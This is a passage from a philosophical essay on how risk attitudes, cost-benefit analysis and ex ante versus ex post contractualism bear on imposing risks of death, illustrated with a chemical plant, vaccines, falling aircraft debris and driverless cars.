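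Buchak also distinguishes coherent risk attitudes from reasonable ones, which she thinks are a somewhat narrower group. A woman who never leaves home because she might die in a car accident can have a coherent attitude to risk, but most people would think she gives the worst case far too much weight. Buchak uses "reasonable" to describe how sensibly someone weighs her own prospects, while Sibley uses it to describe how she treats other people. A resident could therefore be unreasonably timid in Buchak's sense without doing anything unfair to the plant's owner.

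### What each person would pay

Economists usually take people's valuations as given. If the neighbour would pay $200 to avoid the risk, a cost-benefit analyst records $200, whether the reason is her children, her salary or her caution. One advantage is that no official has to decide which reasons for wanting safety are good.

Health economists, by contrast, often measure a treatment's value in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Many work out how much less by asking people to compare states of health with no risk involved. Thoma points out that an analyst who then recommends the treatment with the highest expected total is treating every patient as risk-neutral, and would choose the 10% chance of losing eighteen years even for the cautious patient. So two analysts can both claim to respect people's values and still disagree about whether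 those values include attitudes to risk.

Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay, which is a more familiar problem. If two people have the same ends and the same risk attitude, and each would give up 0.2% of her income to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the one who earns $50,000 will pay $100 and the one who earns $500,000 will pay $1,000. The implied values of a statistical life are $10 million and $100 million. An analyst who used these figures to choose a site for a plant would put it in the poorer person's district, even if it exposed nearly ten times as many people there as it would in the richer district.

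A World Bank memo signed in 1991 by Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, argued that pollution harmful to health belongs in the country with the lowest wages, because illness and death cost the least in lost earnings there. Summers later said that the passage was ironic, but an analyst who measures harm in money and ignores differences in wealth can easily reach the same conclusion.

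As with Waisman's bridge workers, the economist's best defence depends on paying the people at risk. If the owner pays each resident of a poor town $150 for a danger she values at $100, moving the plant to a rich suburb would leave her $50 worse off by her own reckoning. Anyone who wants to protect the residents from this bargain should probably worry more about their poverty than about the plant. But the same figures also justify endangering the people with the least money without paying them.

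Governments can avoid some of this by using one value for everyone. The US Department of Transportation applies a single national figure regardless of the income of the people at risk, so a road in a rich county gets no extra protection because its residents are rich. This is fairer when taxpayers pay for the safety, but it can work against the poor when buyers have to pay for it themselves. A compulsory device that costs $120 and removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of death passes the department's test, since the protection is worth $142 at $14.2 million per life. A driver who values her safety at $8 million on the same scale would pay only $80 for it, so the rule leaves her $40 worse off by her own valuation.

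### Ranking interests by how urgent they are

Keating rejects willingness to pay as the measure and ranks people's interests by how much anyone would need them, whatever her aims. T. M. Scanlon gave the classic argument for this kind of ranking in *Preference and Urgency* (1975), which holds that how much a person wants something does not determine how strong a claim it gives her on others. A man might go without decent food to build a monument to his god, but it does not follow that other people have as strong a duty to help him build it as they would have to feed him.

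In the plant example, this approach treats the two neighbours' interest in staying alive as equally urgent, although one would pay $100 for the filter and the other $200. Being able to pay more does not give a rich resident a stronger claim to safety. The approach also explains why officials might override people's valuations in public decisions without telling them how to live. Keating describes a division of labour in which people are mainly responsible for their own happiness, while the state secures the conditions they need to pursue it. The mountaineer can therefore risk her life to reach a summit, but her willingness to do so does not permit anyone else to risk her life for profit.

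Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, warns that arguments like this may prove less than Keating wants. Slavny separates objections to maximising wealth from objections to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is permissible depends only on the value of the resulting state of affairs. He argues that some forms of consequentialism can accommodate at least some aspects of Keating's theory, and objective valuation is among the features he examines. A consequentialist could adopt it by dropping willingness to pay, counting a lost life as equally bad whoever loses it, giving urgent interests much more weight than luxuries, and then adding everything up. Objective valuation would protect the poor from an analyst who sends pollution to whoever would accept it for the least money, but the interests of ten residents could still be outweighed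 by interests of the same kind if enough other people had them.

Kaplow and Shavell's objection to compulsory brakes also applies to ranking safety above income. If all million residents valued avoiding the danger at $100 and wanted the $150 instead, an official who insisted on the filter because safety is more urgent would leave every resident worse off by their own valuation. Keating could answer that safety is a claim the residents hold against the owner and are free to give up. This seems right, but the official would then have to ask whether they want to give it up, so their own valuations would still matter.

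A ranking of interests also does not settle how to treat attitudes to risk. It can tell the official that death is far worse than losing $150, but not whether to weight a 1 in 100,000 chance of death at its plain probability or at twice that. She needs a view on this even if she has already decided what all the outcomes are worth.

### Choosing a risk attitude for other people

Contractualists run into this problem when they look for a level of risk that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Tobey Scharding argues that the thresholds earlier contractualists proposed fail because people's risk preferences differ. Any threshold that suits the average person will look reckless to someone more cautious, who could reasonably reject it. Scharding proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below the corresponding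 threshold.

An average of risk attitudes has a clear advantage over an average of willingness to pay, because it gives a rich person's caution no more weight than a poor person's. But it does not obviously answer the objection that motivated it. A resident who is much more cautious than average can still object that the threshold exposes her to a risk she reasonably refuses. Scharding could reply that giving her a veto would impose her caution on everyone else, and that the average at least takes account of every person's attitude. That is a good argument that the average is a fair compromise, but it does not show that nobody could reasonably reject it.

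Buchak starts from choices on behalf of a single person. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly relieves a pulled muscle. He might sensibly choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know his preferences should choose ice. If a pulled muscle were incredibly unlikely, heat would be all right. She proposes two rules:

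- If we know which risks a person is willing to take, we should choose as he would.
- If we don't know, we should use the most risk-avoidant of the reasonable attitudes.

She contrasts this with buying him ice cream. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy him chocolate, even though many prefer vanilla. But the fact that most people would accept the heat is not a strong enough reason to apply it if a sizeable minority would refuse. On that view, the official should not approve the plant just because most residents would take the $150.

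The cautious rule works well for the shoulder because ice is clearly the safer choice, but in public decisions the safer choice is often less clear. Suppose the plant makes a medicine, and the cost of a filter would raise its price beyond what some patients can afford. The official then puts the residents at risk if she does not require the filter and the patients at risk if she does. The cautious rule does not help her until she has decided whose worst outcome to guard against.

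Philosophers also disagree about the rule for cases where we know the other person's risk attitudes. Thoma quotes Luc Bovens, who thinks it reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves, since the person who decides will feel responsible if things go badly. She also describes a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose for them. People were more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings and bolder in other settings. So ordinary practice gives little support to a strict duty to follow other people's risk attitudes, although people may have such a duty and fail to meet it.

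Deference becomes harder when a decision affects several people. In *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020), Simon Blessenohl showed that respecting everyone's attitudes to risk can conflict with choosing an option that is certain to turn out better. In a small example, Ann is risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p², and Bob is risk-inclined, with r(p) = √p. Both value every healthy year equally. An official must choose between two health programmes whose results depend on a fair coin toss.

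| Extra healthy years | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | Ann 4, Bob 10 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Programme B | Ann 10, Bob 6 | Ann 0, Bob 6 |

Programme A gives Ann four healthy years for certain and Bob a coin flip between ten years and none. Programme B gives Ann the coin flip and Bob six certain years. Both prefer A, because Ann values the gamble at 2.5 years, less than the certain four, and Bob values it at about 7.1, more than the certain six. Yet B is sure to produce two more healthy years in total. However the coin lands, the person with the gamble gets the same number of years under either programme, while the other person gets six under B but only four under A.

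An official who cares only about the results, and not about which of the two people gets which, should choose programme B before the coin is tossed. But she would have to overrule both people she is trying to help. Treating Ann and Bob as risk-neutral would remove the conflict, since both would then prefer B, but they are not risk-neutral. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) prove a related result, that no measure of how well off a single person is can at once be rational, respect individual preferences, and ignore risk attitudes where there is no risk.

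Thoma thinks the case for deference depends on what risk attitudes are. If the cautious patient cares about the chances themselves, a doctor who gambles with her eighteen years deprives her of something she values, even if the gamble succeeds. The usual reasons for respecting her ends then also apply to her risk attitude. But if caution is only her way of pursuing longer life, a doctor who gambles and wins has given her everything she wanted.

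Thoma compares the second possibility to a habit of always taking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which someone else doing the shopping has no duty to follow. Caution about death seems more important to a person than that, and Thoma allows that it might be part of the person's character or a considered resolution. Even so, a cautious person might be happy for her lawyer or doctor to be bolder than she is.

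### Evidence on which risks people accept

Researchers have tried to infer which risks people accept from what they do. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used American data on activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and electricity generation to compare deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of the benefit in dollars. He estimated the benefit of voluntary activities from what participants spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones from their contribution to people's income. He concluded that, for similar benefits, the public accepted voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones.

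Starr had only a few activities to compare, and Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen found in 1975 that his results were very sensitive to how one analysed the data. He also assumed that if a risk had existed for a long time, society had accepted it, but people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't change it.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people directly. Their 76 participants, from an American civic organisation called the League of Women Voters, rated the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. They also said how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They thought most of the risks were already too high. The risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits, but they would accept higher risks where the benefits were greater.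 They also tolerated more risk from activities that people chose, controlled or understood well.

This supports Starr's view that people care whether a risk is voluntary, though not his factor of a thousand. It also shows why voluntariness is hard to study on its own. Skiing is voluntary, but it is also familiar, partly under the skier's control and unlikely to kill many people at once. The 76 participants were members of a civic organisation, not a representative sample of any country. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the study with a later American sample in 2016 and found a broadly similar pattern of attitudes. In a 1986 comparison, Hungarian students rated most hazards as less risky than American students did, so the pattern may be more stable than how risky people judge hazards to be.

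The largest international study of risk attitudes is *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), by Armin Falk and colleagues. They surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries, mostly with nationally representative samples. Participants rated their own willingness to take risks and made a series of hypothetical choices between a certain payment and an even chance of winning a larger sum. Roughly nine-tenths of the variation in willingness to take risks was between people in the same country. An official therefore cannot learn much about a resident's attitude to risk from the resident's nationality.

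These choices were about winning money, so they do not show how people would weigh a small chance of death. They also cannot separate risk attitudes in Buchak's sense from differences in what money is worth to people. Someone may prefer a guaranteed $100 to an even chance of $250 because she gives the bad outcome extra weight, or because $100 would pay an urgent bill and another $150 would buy nothing she needs.

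### How much of the disagreement is error

Cass Sunstein, a scholar of risk regulation who oversaw federal rules in the Obama administration, gives a less flattering explanation of public disagreement. As Keating reports his view, thinking about risk will be full of sentimentality and "cognitive error" until people accept cost-benefit analysis. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein described asking some law students what they would pay to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer, and others what they would pay to eliminate a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. The first risk was ten times as great, but the average payment to eliminate it was far less than ten times as high.

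This is good evidence of error, and risk attitudes like those in the table above do not justify it. Someone with r(p) = p² gives about twice the usual weight to both cancer risks, so she should still pay roughly ten times as much to remove the larger one. If she would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and $50 to avoid a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, her implied value of a statistical life rises from $10 million to $50 million merely because the risk is smaller. Only a very unusual risk function would justify that. But a woman who would pay $200 and $20 for the same reductions is consistent, and an official has no grounds for correcting her just because most people would pay $100 and $10.

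Other disagreements with experts come from what people care about rather than from mistakes about the numbers. When Paul Slovic and colleagues compared the public with risk experts in 1979, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members also estimated that nuclear power would cause fewer deaths in an ordinary year than any of the others. They were worried mainly about the possibility of a disaster. Showing them the correct annual death toll would not have removed that worry, though they might still have been wrong about how likely a disaster was.

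People who struggle to explain how they value a risk may still be right. Keating (2019) discusses Robert MacCoun's report that many of his students scowl at expert valuations of human life but struggle to say why. The students may have been confused, or they may have been objecting to adding up money and lives across different people, an objection that philosophers have needed whole books to explain.

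Researchers could find out how much disagreement is error by giving people clear information about a risk, checking that they understood it, and asking about several probabilities to see whether their answers were consistent. Choices like Thoma's two treatments, which involve no money, would help separate risk attitudes from wealth. If most of the disagreement disappeared, Sunstein would be largely right, and officials could use the remaining valuations without much fear of overriding anyone. If it persisted, officials would have to decide whether to defer to people's risk attitudes, and to do that they would have to answer Thoma's question about what those attitudes are.

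Deferring to everyone's valuation would be expensive even if all the residents were well informed and consistent. Suppose 900,000 of them value the danger at $100 and 100,000 value it at $200. Paying each person exactly her own valuation would cost the owner $110 million, which is less than the $150 million filter. But he cannot tell who is in which group, and anyone who would settle for $100 has a reason to ask for $200. Paying everyone $200 would cost $200 million, so if he must leave nobody worse off by her own valuation, buying the filter is cheaper.

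## Whether a small chance of death is a small burden

Suppose the chemical plant's owner leaves out the $150 million filter and instead pays each of the million residents $150 a year to bear a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Each resident would pay $100 to avoid that risk, so each considers herself better off with the payment, but about ten of them will die this year.

Contractualists compare individual people's complaints, so they need to know how strong a resident's complaint is. Ex ante contractualists look at her prospects before anyone knows who will die. They multiply the harm by its probability, which makes her complaint a hundred-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. $150 is more than enough to answer it, so the owner may leave out the filter. Ex post contractualists look at the harms people will in fact suffer. Somebody will almost certainly die, and that person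 can object that she lost her life so that the others could have $150 each. Nobody who has to give up $150 for the filter has nearly as strong an objection, so the owner must buy it.

### Fried's dilemma

Barbara Fried thinks neither view will give contractualists what they want. She writes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the ex ante view "proves too little" and the ex post view "proves too much".

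The ex post view runs into trouble if the filter is more expensive. At $15 billion a year, it would cost each resident $15,000. Dying is still much worse than being $15,000 poorer, so the dead residents' objection still wins. The town would have to spend $1.5 billion for each life saved, although no resident would pay more than $100 for her own share of the protection. Where no precaution will prevent every death, people would have to give up the activity. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses air travel, where falling aircraft parts occasionally hit people on the ground. He quotes Aaron James, who warned that on the ex post view complaints of death "will always carry the day". Fried calls the result "moral gridlock", John Broome's term, because somebody could veto virtually every action.

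The ex ante view avoids gridlock, but it may also bring back the adding up of costs and benefits across people that contractualists wanted to exclude. Fried argues that people who know only their chances will choose the rules with the best expected results for themselves. If risks and benefits are spread fairly evenly, those are also the rules with the largest total benefit. When the residents pay for the filter equally, each wants it only if her share is below $100. For a million residents, that makes the limit $100 million in total, the same limit a cost-benefit analyst would set.

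Fried accepts that the two methods give different results when some people are known in advance to face much more of the danger than others. She thinks such cases are rare for bodily harm, because we usually don't know who is at unusual risk. That seems hasty, since people who live beside a chemical works or under a flight path know they are at unusual risk, and so do the regulators.

Many contractualists have tried to combine the two views by giving full weight to a harm that is certain to happen to a known person and discounting other harms. Scanlon thought the television station should interrupt its broadcast of the football match to help the injured technician. But he also thought the station could build new transmission towers if it took adequate precautions, even though some of the builders would probably suffer injuries as bad as the technician's. Fried suspects that the real difference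 is that the station knows the technician is injured but can only predict that some builders will be.

She does not think this difference can determine which acts are permissible. Even someone who fires a gun at another person's head isn't certain to hurt him, since the gun may misfire. And whether a harm looks certain depends on how many acts one considers together. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and doctors give it to ten million people, one can describe the danger as a one in a million chance of death for each patient or as ten deaths. Both describe the same vaccinations, so it would be odd if the first description made them permissible and the second made them wrong.

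James responded to the dilemma by choosing the ex ante view. Scanlon later moved away from the ex post view and credited an early version of a paper by Johann Frick for the change.

### Frick's three vaccines

*Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) contains the best-known defence of the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes its central example before criticising it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless an official orders one of three vaccines.

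| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others |
| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, and 1,000 children die whose names the official already knows |

Rüger supposes that a life in full health counts as 10, a life with one paralysed leg as 8, and death as 0. Any contractualist would then readily say that the official should pick vaccine 1 over vaccine 3. A doomed child loses 8 under vaccine 3, because she would otherwise have lived with a paralysed leg, while each of the other children loses only 2 under vaccine 1.

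Contractualists disagree about vaccine 2. About 1,000 children will die from it, and the chance that none will is practically zero. On the ex post view, those deaths rule it out, just as they rule out vaccine 3. Frick would choose vaccine 2. He imagines choosing for a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, while vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would pick vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, and the public choice is just a million choices like the one for Ann. An official who picks vaccine 2 can tell every family afterwards, including the bereaved ones, that she did what was best for their child given what she knew, which she couldn't tell any family if she picked vaccine 1.

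Rüger admits to finding this argument "very seductive". It rests on what economists call the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative does.

But the argument permits many deaths. On Rüger's figures, Ann does better with vaccine 2 as long as her chance of dying is below 20%. At 19%, about 190,000 children would die so that the other 810,000 could keep the use of both legs. Sune Holm, who defended the ex post view in 2018, worries that Frick's approach could permit policies much riskier than any we now allow. He also complains that Frick doesn't explain how to compare a 1 in 1,000 chance of death with a paralysed leg. Frick's supporters could answer that 8 is too low a value for life with one paralysed leg. If the value is 9.9, the limit falls to a 1% chance of death. That still allows almost 10,000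 deaths, but hardly anyone who shared this valuation would call vaccine 2 reckless if they were choosing for their own child alone.

### Known and unknown victims

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to roughly the same number of deaths, but Frick thinks they differ morally. With vaccine 2, the official knows that someone will die but not who, while with vaccine 3 she knows who it will be. People tend to care more about saving an identified person than about preventing a statistical death, and Frick's theory would turn this tendency into a principle.

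Rüger tests the principle with a small change to vaccine 3. Doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 for whom the vaccine won't work, but a computer failure has erased their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1% chance of being among them. Ann's guardian would therefore accept the vaccine, and Frick has to allow it, even though he forbids the original vaccine 3. Rüger can't see what has improved, since the same number of children are just as certain to die and the only change is that the official doesn't know who they are.

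If a danger is easier to justify while nobody knows whom it threatens, the plant's owner has a reason not to find out. Suppose the whole danger falls on 1,000 residents with a rare gene, each of whom has a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Once a blood test has identified them, $150 is far too little to answer their complaints. Frick excuses ignorance only when getting the information would cost more than we can justifiably be expected to spend, so he would require the owner to pay for a cheap test. If the test is too expensive, he would let the owner skip it and treat these residents as facing the same 1 in 100,000 risk as everyone else.

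Rüger's other example is more contrived but shows the structure better. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box or at the other 25. Shooting at the ordinary box will kill the person inside. If the villain shoots at the other 25, the glass will stop the bullets but cut the people behind it, permanently disfiguring them and lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. When the bystander can see that a hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that he should protect her, because she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5.

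Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has an expected level of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. All 26 have better prospects if he shoots at the ordinary box, so on Frick's view the bystander should let him kill whoever is in it.

The right choice depends on the number of hostages. With 21 of them the two options would be equal, and with 20 the bystander should protect the person in the ordinary box. Adding six people to those 20 doesn't change what any one person can lose, but it determines whether somebody dies. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger thinks it is the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. But his view also faces a difficulty. Every hostage, including the one who would die, has reason to ask for the shot at the ordinary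 box, so a bystander who refuses can't say he is acting on any hostage's wishes.

Frick argues for favouring known victims in some cases. Suppose a miner is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead pay for safety work that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving an expected two lives. Frick would rescue the trapped man, because he faces certain death and each of the others would gain only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. Rüger replies that this argument favours whoever has the strongest claim, who needn't be the person whose name we know. It doesn't help with the opaque boxes case, where all the hostages have equal claims. He also denies that ex post contractualists must abandon the trapped man, since there is only about a 60% chance that the safety work would save two or more people.

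With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save an expected twenty lives. Frick concedes that his theory then "goes too far" in rescuing the one, and he appeals to the greater loss of life as a separate moral reason outside contractualism. Rüger objects that a theory doesn't explain much if its holder can appeal to utilitarian reasons whenever it gives the wrong answer. The ex post view has an advantage in this case because at least two preventable deaths are practically certain among 1,000 miners. Those deaths are as bad for the people who die as the trapped man's death is for him, so Scanlon's argument for saving two swimmers instead of one applies. In the vaccine case, the ex post contractualist may also want reasons from outside her theory, since it would leave a million children with a paralysed leg.

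The newest defence of favouring known people uses ex post contractualism. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) imagines an agent who must choose between two acts. He can take a revolver with one round in its six chambers and fire it once at a person in front of him, or he can destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Each act has a one in six chance of killing someone. Zameska thinks the agent should destroy the box, because contractualism requires us to justify our acts to actual people, and the person in front of the gun certainly exists. If the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person without sparing anyone.

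This gives contractualists a reason, independent of discounting, to favour identified victims. The reason is less persuasive if someone is in the box, because she could complain that she counted for less only because no one could see her. It makes no difference in the plant and vaccine cases, where everyone in danger certainly exists.

### Policies that later require a known victim

A policy can improve everyone's prospects when it is adopted and still lead to a moment when someone must knowingly let a particular person die. Fried takes an example from Frances Kamm in which a town wants to let its ambulances speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks the town may do this, since people often accept a small risk of death in return for a better chance of survival. But suppose an ambulance is about to hit a pedestrian, and the five patients inside will die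 if it brakes. Kamm says the town may not fit its ambulances with a device that stops the driver from braking in such cases. Once the ambulance is about to hit someone, the death would be deliberate, and the risk would no longer be in the pedestrian's interest.

When the town decides, however, the device improves everyone's chances of survival, because each person is five times as likely to be one of the patients as to be the pedestrian. An ex ante contractualist who considered only people's chances at that time would have to approve of the device.

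Frick avoids this with what he calls a decomposition test. He breaks a policy into steps and requires that each step be justifiable to everybody, given what is known when it is taken. Zameska points out that the test therefore depends on how the risks are distributed at the moment of choice, regardless of how they were distributed earlier. The test allows an ambulance to speed because nobody knows whom it might hit, but it doesn't allow the driver to keep going towards a pedestrian he can see.

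The plant also passes Frick's test, because its emissions kill people without anyone making a further decision. But suppose that once a year an alarm shows poisonous gas drifting towards a house where a man is asleep, and the operator can save him only by halting production. That would cost $20 million, or $20 for each resident. Each resident has a one in a million chance of being the man in the house, and would pay $10 to avoid that risk. Every resident therefore has an interest in agreeing beforehand that the operator will ignore such alarms. Under Frick's test, she may not ignore them. So the residents must pay $20 million to save the sleeping man, although the owner may leave out a filter that would save lives at $15 million each.

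Most people would probably want the operator to stop the gas. Fried asks why the ten who die from ordinary emissions should get less protection. The philosopher James Lenman suggests that if a policy is unacceptable to anyone at some time, it is plausibly unacceptable at all times. But the ten would also object if they learned in time that the emissions would kill them. The sleeping man has a stronger claim only because an alarm went off. Fried calls principles that depend on this kind of chance event "morally arbitrary and unstable".

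### Discounting by the chance that anyone dies

Ex post contractualists need a reason to protect the ten when leaving out the filter improves every resident's prospects. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve offered one in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013). If the official knew who the ten were, she would want the filter for their sake. She already knows there will be about ten of them, so she can tell what she would decide without learning their names. An ex ante contractualist can reply that knowing the names would change what the official could say to each resident, since without them she can truthfully tell everyone that the $150 is a good bargain.

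Holm thinks it is wrong to give vaccine 2 because it will kill someone. The probabilities matter as the official's evidence for whether to expect a death, which is a separate point that this exchange conflates with the first. Showing that the vaccine is a good bet for each child, including Ann, therefore doesn't settle whether it is right to give it to all of them.

The ex post view also needs a way to treat harms that may never happen to anybody. Michael Otsuka would discount a harm by the improbability that *anyone* will suffer it, instead of by each person's own chance of escaping it. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends a rule of this general kind, under which an option is permissible if the expected strength of the strongest complaint against it is no higher than that of the strongest complaint against the alternative.

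Somebody is almost certain to die if the plant leaves out the filter, so the discount is negligible and the complaint against leaving it out has almost the full weight of a death. A woman driving to the shops has perhaps a one in a hundred million chance of killing somebody, so the complaint against her trip is tiny. The rule therefore seems to prohibit leaving out the filter but allow ordinary driving.

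But this result depends on how one groups the risks. Suppose a million household furnaces replace the plant, and each gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and saves its owner $150. There are still ten deaths a year and the same total savings. But each owner will almost certainly kill nobody, so the complaint against her is only a hundred-thousandth as strong as a complaint about a certain death. Ex post contractualists can answer that they judge general principles rather than single acts, and that permitting all million furnaces will certainly lead to someone's death. That answer treats the furnaces and the plant alike, as it should. But permitting people to drive to the shops will also certainly lead to someone's death, so the gridlock problem returns.

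Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes to keep the ex ante view but discount complaints only by objective risk, meaning chances that exist in the world and not merely in our information. This handles the case of the lost medical records well. The vaccine is certain to fail for a child with certain genes, so her complaint has its full weight even when nobody can identify her. The same is true of the person who is already in the ordinary glass box. But it is hard to find out which risks are objective. Rüger doubts whether objective chances of this kind exist at all, and Frick says that he is discussing only probabilities that reflect our limited knowledge. The proposal would also make the plant owner's duty to buy a filter depend on whether a resident's cancer begins with a truly random event in a cell or follows from features of her body that doctors can't yet measure,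 which is hard to believe.

Jussi Suikkanen offers a different compromise in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). He compares worlds that are alike except that people live by different moral principles, and lets individuals object to the burdens they bear under those principles. His "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under, so a resident who survives the year could also object to having been at risk. Whether the view permits a risk depends largely on how the two kinds of burden compare, since a death counted at its full weight would still outweigh almost any benefit.

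None of these proposals has settled the debate. Rüger's 2025 survey *Contractualism and Risk* still presents the ex ante and ex post approaches as the two main opposing ones, each facing serious objections.

### Fifty cents before or $500,000 afterwards

Endörfer adds an objection about what happens after someone is hurt. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of being badly injured by falling debris. One of those injured is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully compensate him for the injury.

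The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or they could pay 50 cents in advance to everyone under the flight paths and nothing more. Before anyone is injured, either scheme is worth 50 cents to each person, so an ex ante contractualist has no grounds to insist on the first. If the airlines raise the advance payment to $1, she has to prefer the second. Jeb would then have no claim on anyone after losing his arm, because he was already paid $1, a result Endörfer calls callous.

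One reply is that people have a duty to help Jeb whether or not anyone has wronged him. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty requires only something like a lift to the hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. If it requires leaving Jeb as well off as $500,000 would, ex post contractualists can appeal to it too. His injury would then no longer be a decisive objection to air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage over the ex post view, which was that it alone permits such activities.

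The better reply appeals to caution. Most people would rather get $500,000 if they lose an arm than a dollar if they don't, which is why they buy insurance. Endörfer says that a somewhat larger advance payment would win them over. He is right about people who are only mildly cautious. A person with Buchak's squared risk function gives the worst case about twice its normal weight, so she would accept anything above $1. But money also matters more to a farmer who can no longer work, and some people might demand far more. Endörfer mentions a payment of $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating ten injured people would cost $5 million. He replies that contractualists can't add up the cost to the airlines' customers and must look at what each one pays. But if there are 100 million customers, each pays $1,000 for the advance payments and only five cents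 for compensation, which gives each of them a perfectly good individual complaint against the advance payments. So his objection succeeds only against people who would accept a small advance payment instead of compensation.

Compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive than its critics suppose. If Jeb receives $500,000, he no longer has the strongest complaint, and the passengers may fly. Compensation doesn't work this way for deaths. Endörfer accepts that an activity should normally stop when a death is foreseeable and the benefits are much less important than a life. Perhaps, he says, airlines shouldn't fly over residential areas, and governments shouldn't set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths. In defence, he argues that the alternative is to let people do things they foresee will kill someone, for the sake of comparatively minor goods.

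He calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and he treats this as equivalent to near-certainty that someone will. But if the chances are independent, the probability that anyone is hurt is only about 63%, so his test is looser than it sounds. With ten expected deaths, the plant easily meets either standard.

### Driverless cars

Endörfer does allow some activities that foreseeably kill people. If speeding ambulances kill one person and save two, there is a death on each side, and the second patient's life breaks the tie. Driverless cars might be justified in the same way. Suppose a country of 340 million people has 40,000 road deaths a year, and replacing human drivers would reduce this to 10,000. Some of those 10,000, say 4,000, would die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided, but 34,000 people who would have died with human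 drivers would survive.

We don't yet know how close actual cars are to this. In one of the largest peer-reviewed comparisons, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Injury crashes were significantly rarer for Waymo, including those involving cyclists and pedestrians, and injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% rarer.

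The researchers work for Waymo, and the cars drove in only a few American cities. More importantly, 56.7 million miles is too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to cause only about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was below the national one. We also can't tell from crash statistics which victims would have lived with a human driver.

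If the cars reduce deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, both kinds of contractualist can accept them. Each person's average annual risk falls from about 12 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000, so an ex ante contractualist will find few complaints. A careful person who seldom travels might start with a risk of 2 in 100,000 and see it rise, but her complaint would be much weaker than the complaint that people whose risk would fall by 9 in 100,000 could make against forgoing the cars. An ex post contractualist compares the 4,000 with the 34,000 and, because all of them stand to lose their lives, favors the larger group.

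Ex ante and ex post contractualists would disagree if self-driving cars were more convenient but slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose the cars caused 100 more deaths a year and gave every commuter an extra hour a day to read or sleep. Each person's annual risk of death would rise by about 1 in 3.4 million, and avoiding that risk is worth about $3 a year at $10 million per statistical life. An ex ante contractualist would allow the cars, since almost anyone would give up $3 for the extra time. An ex post contractualist would weigh the additional deaths against time to read or sleep, and would reject the cars.

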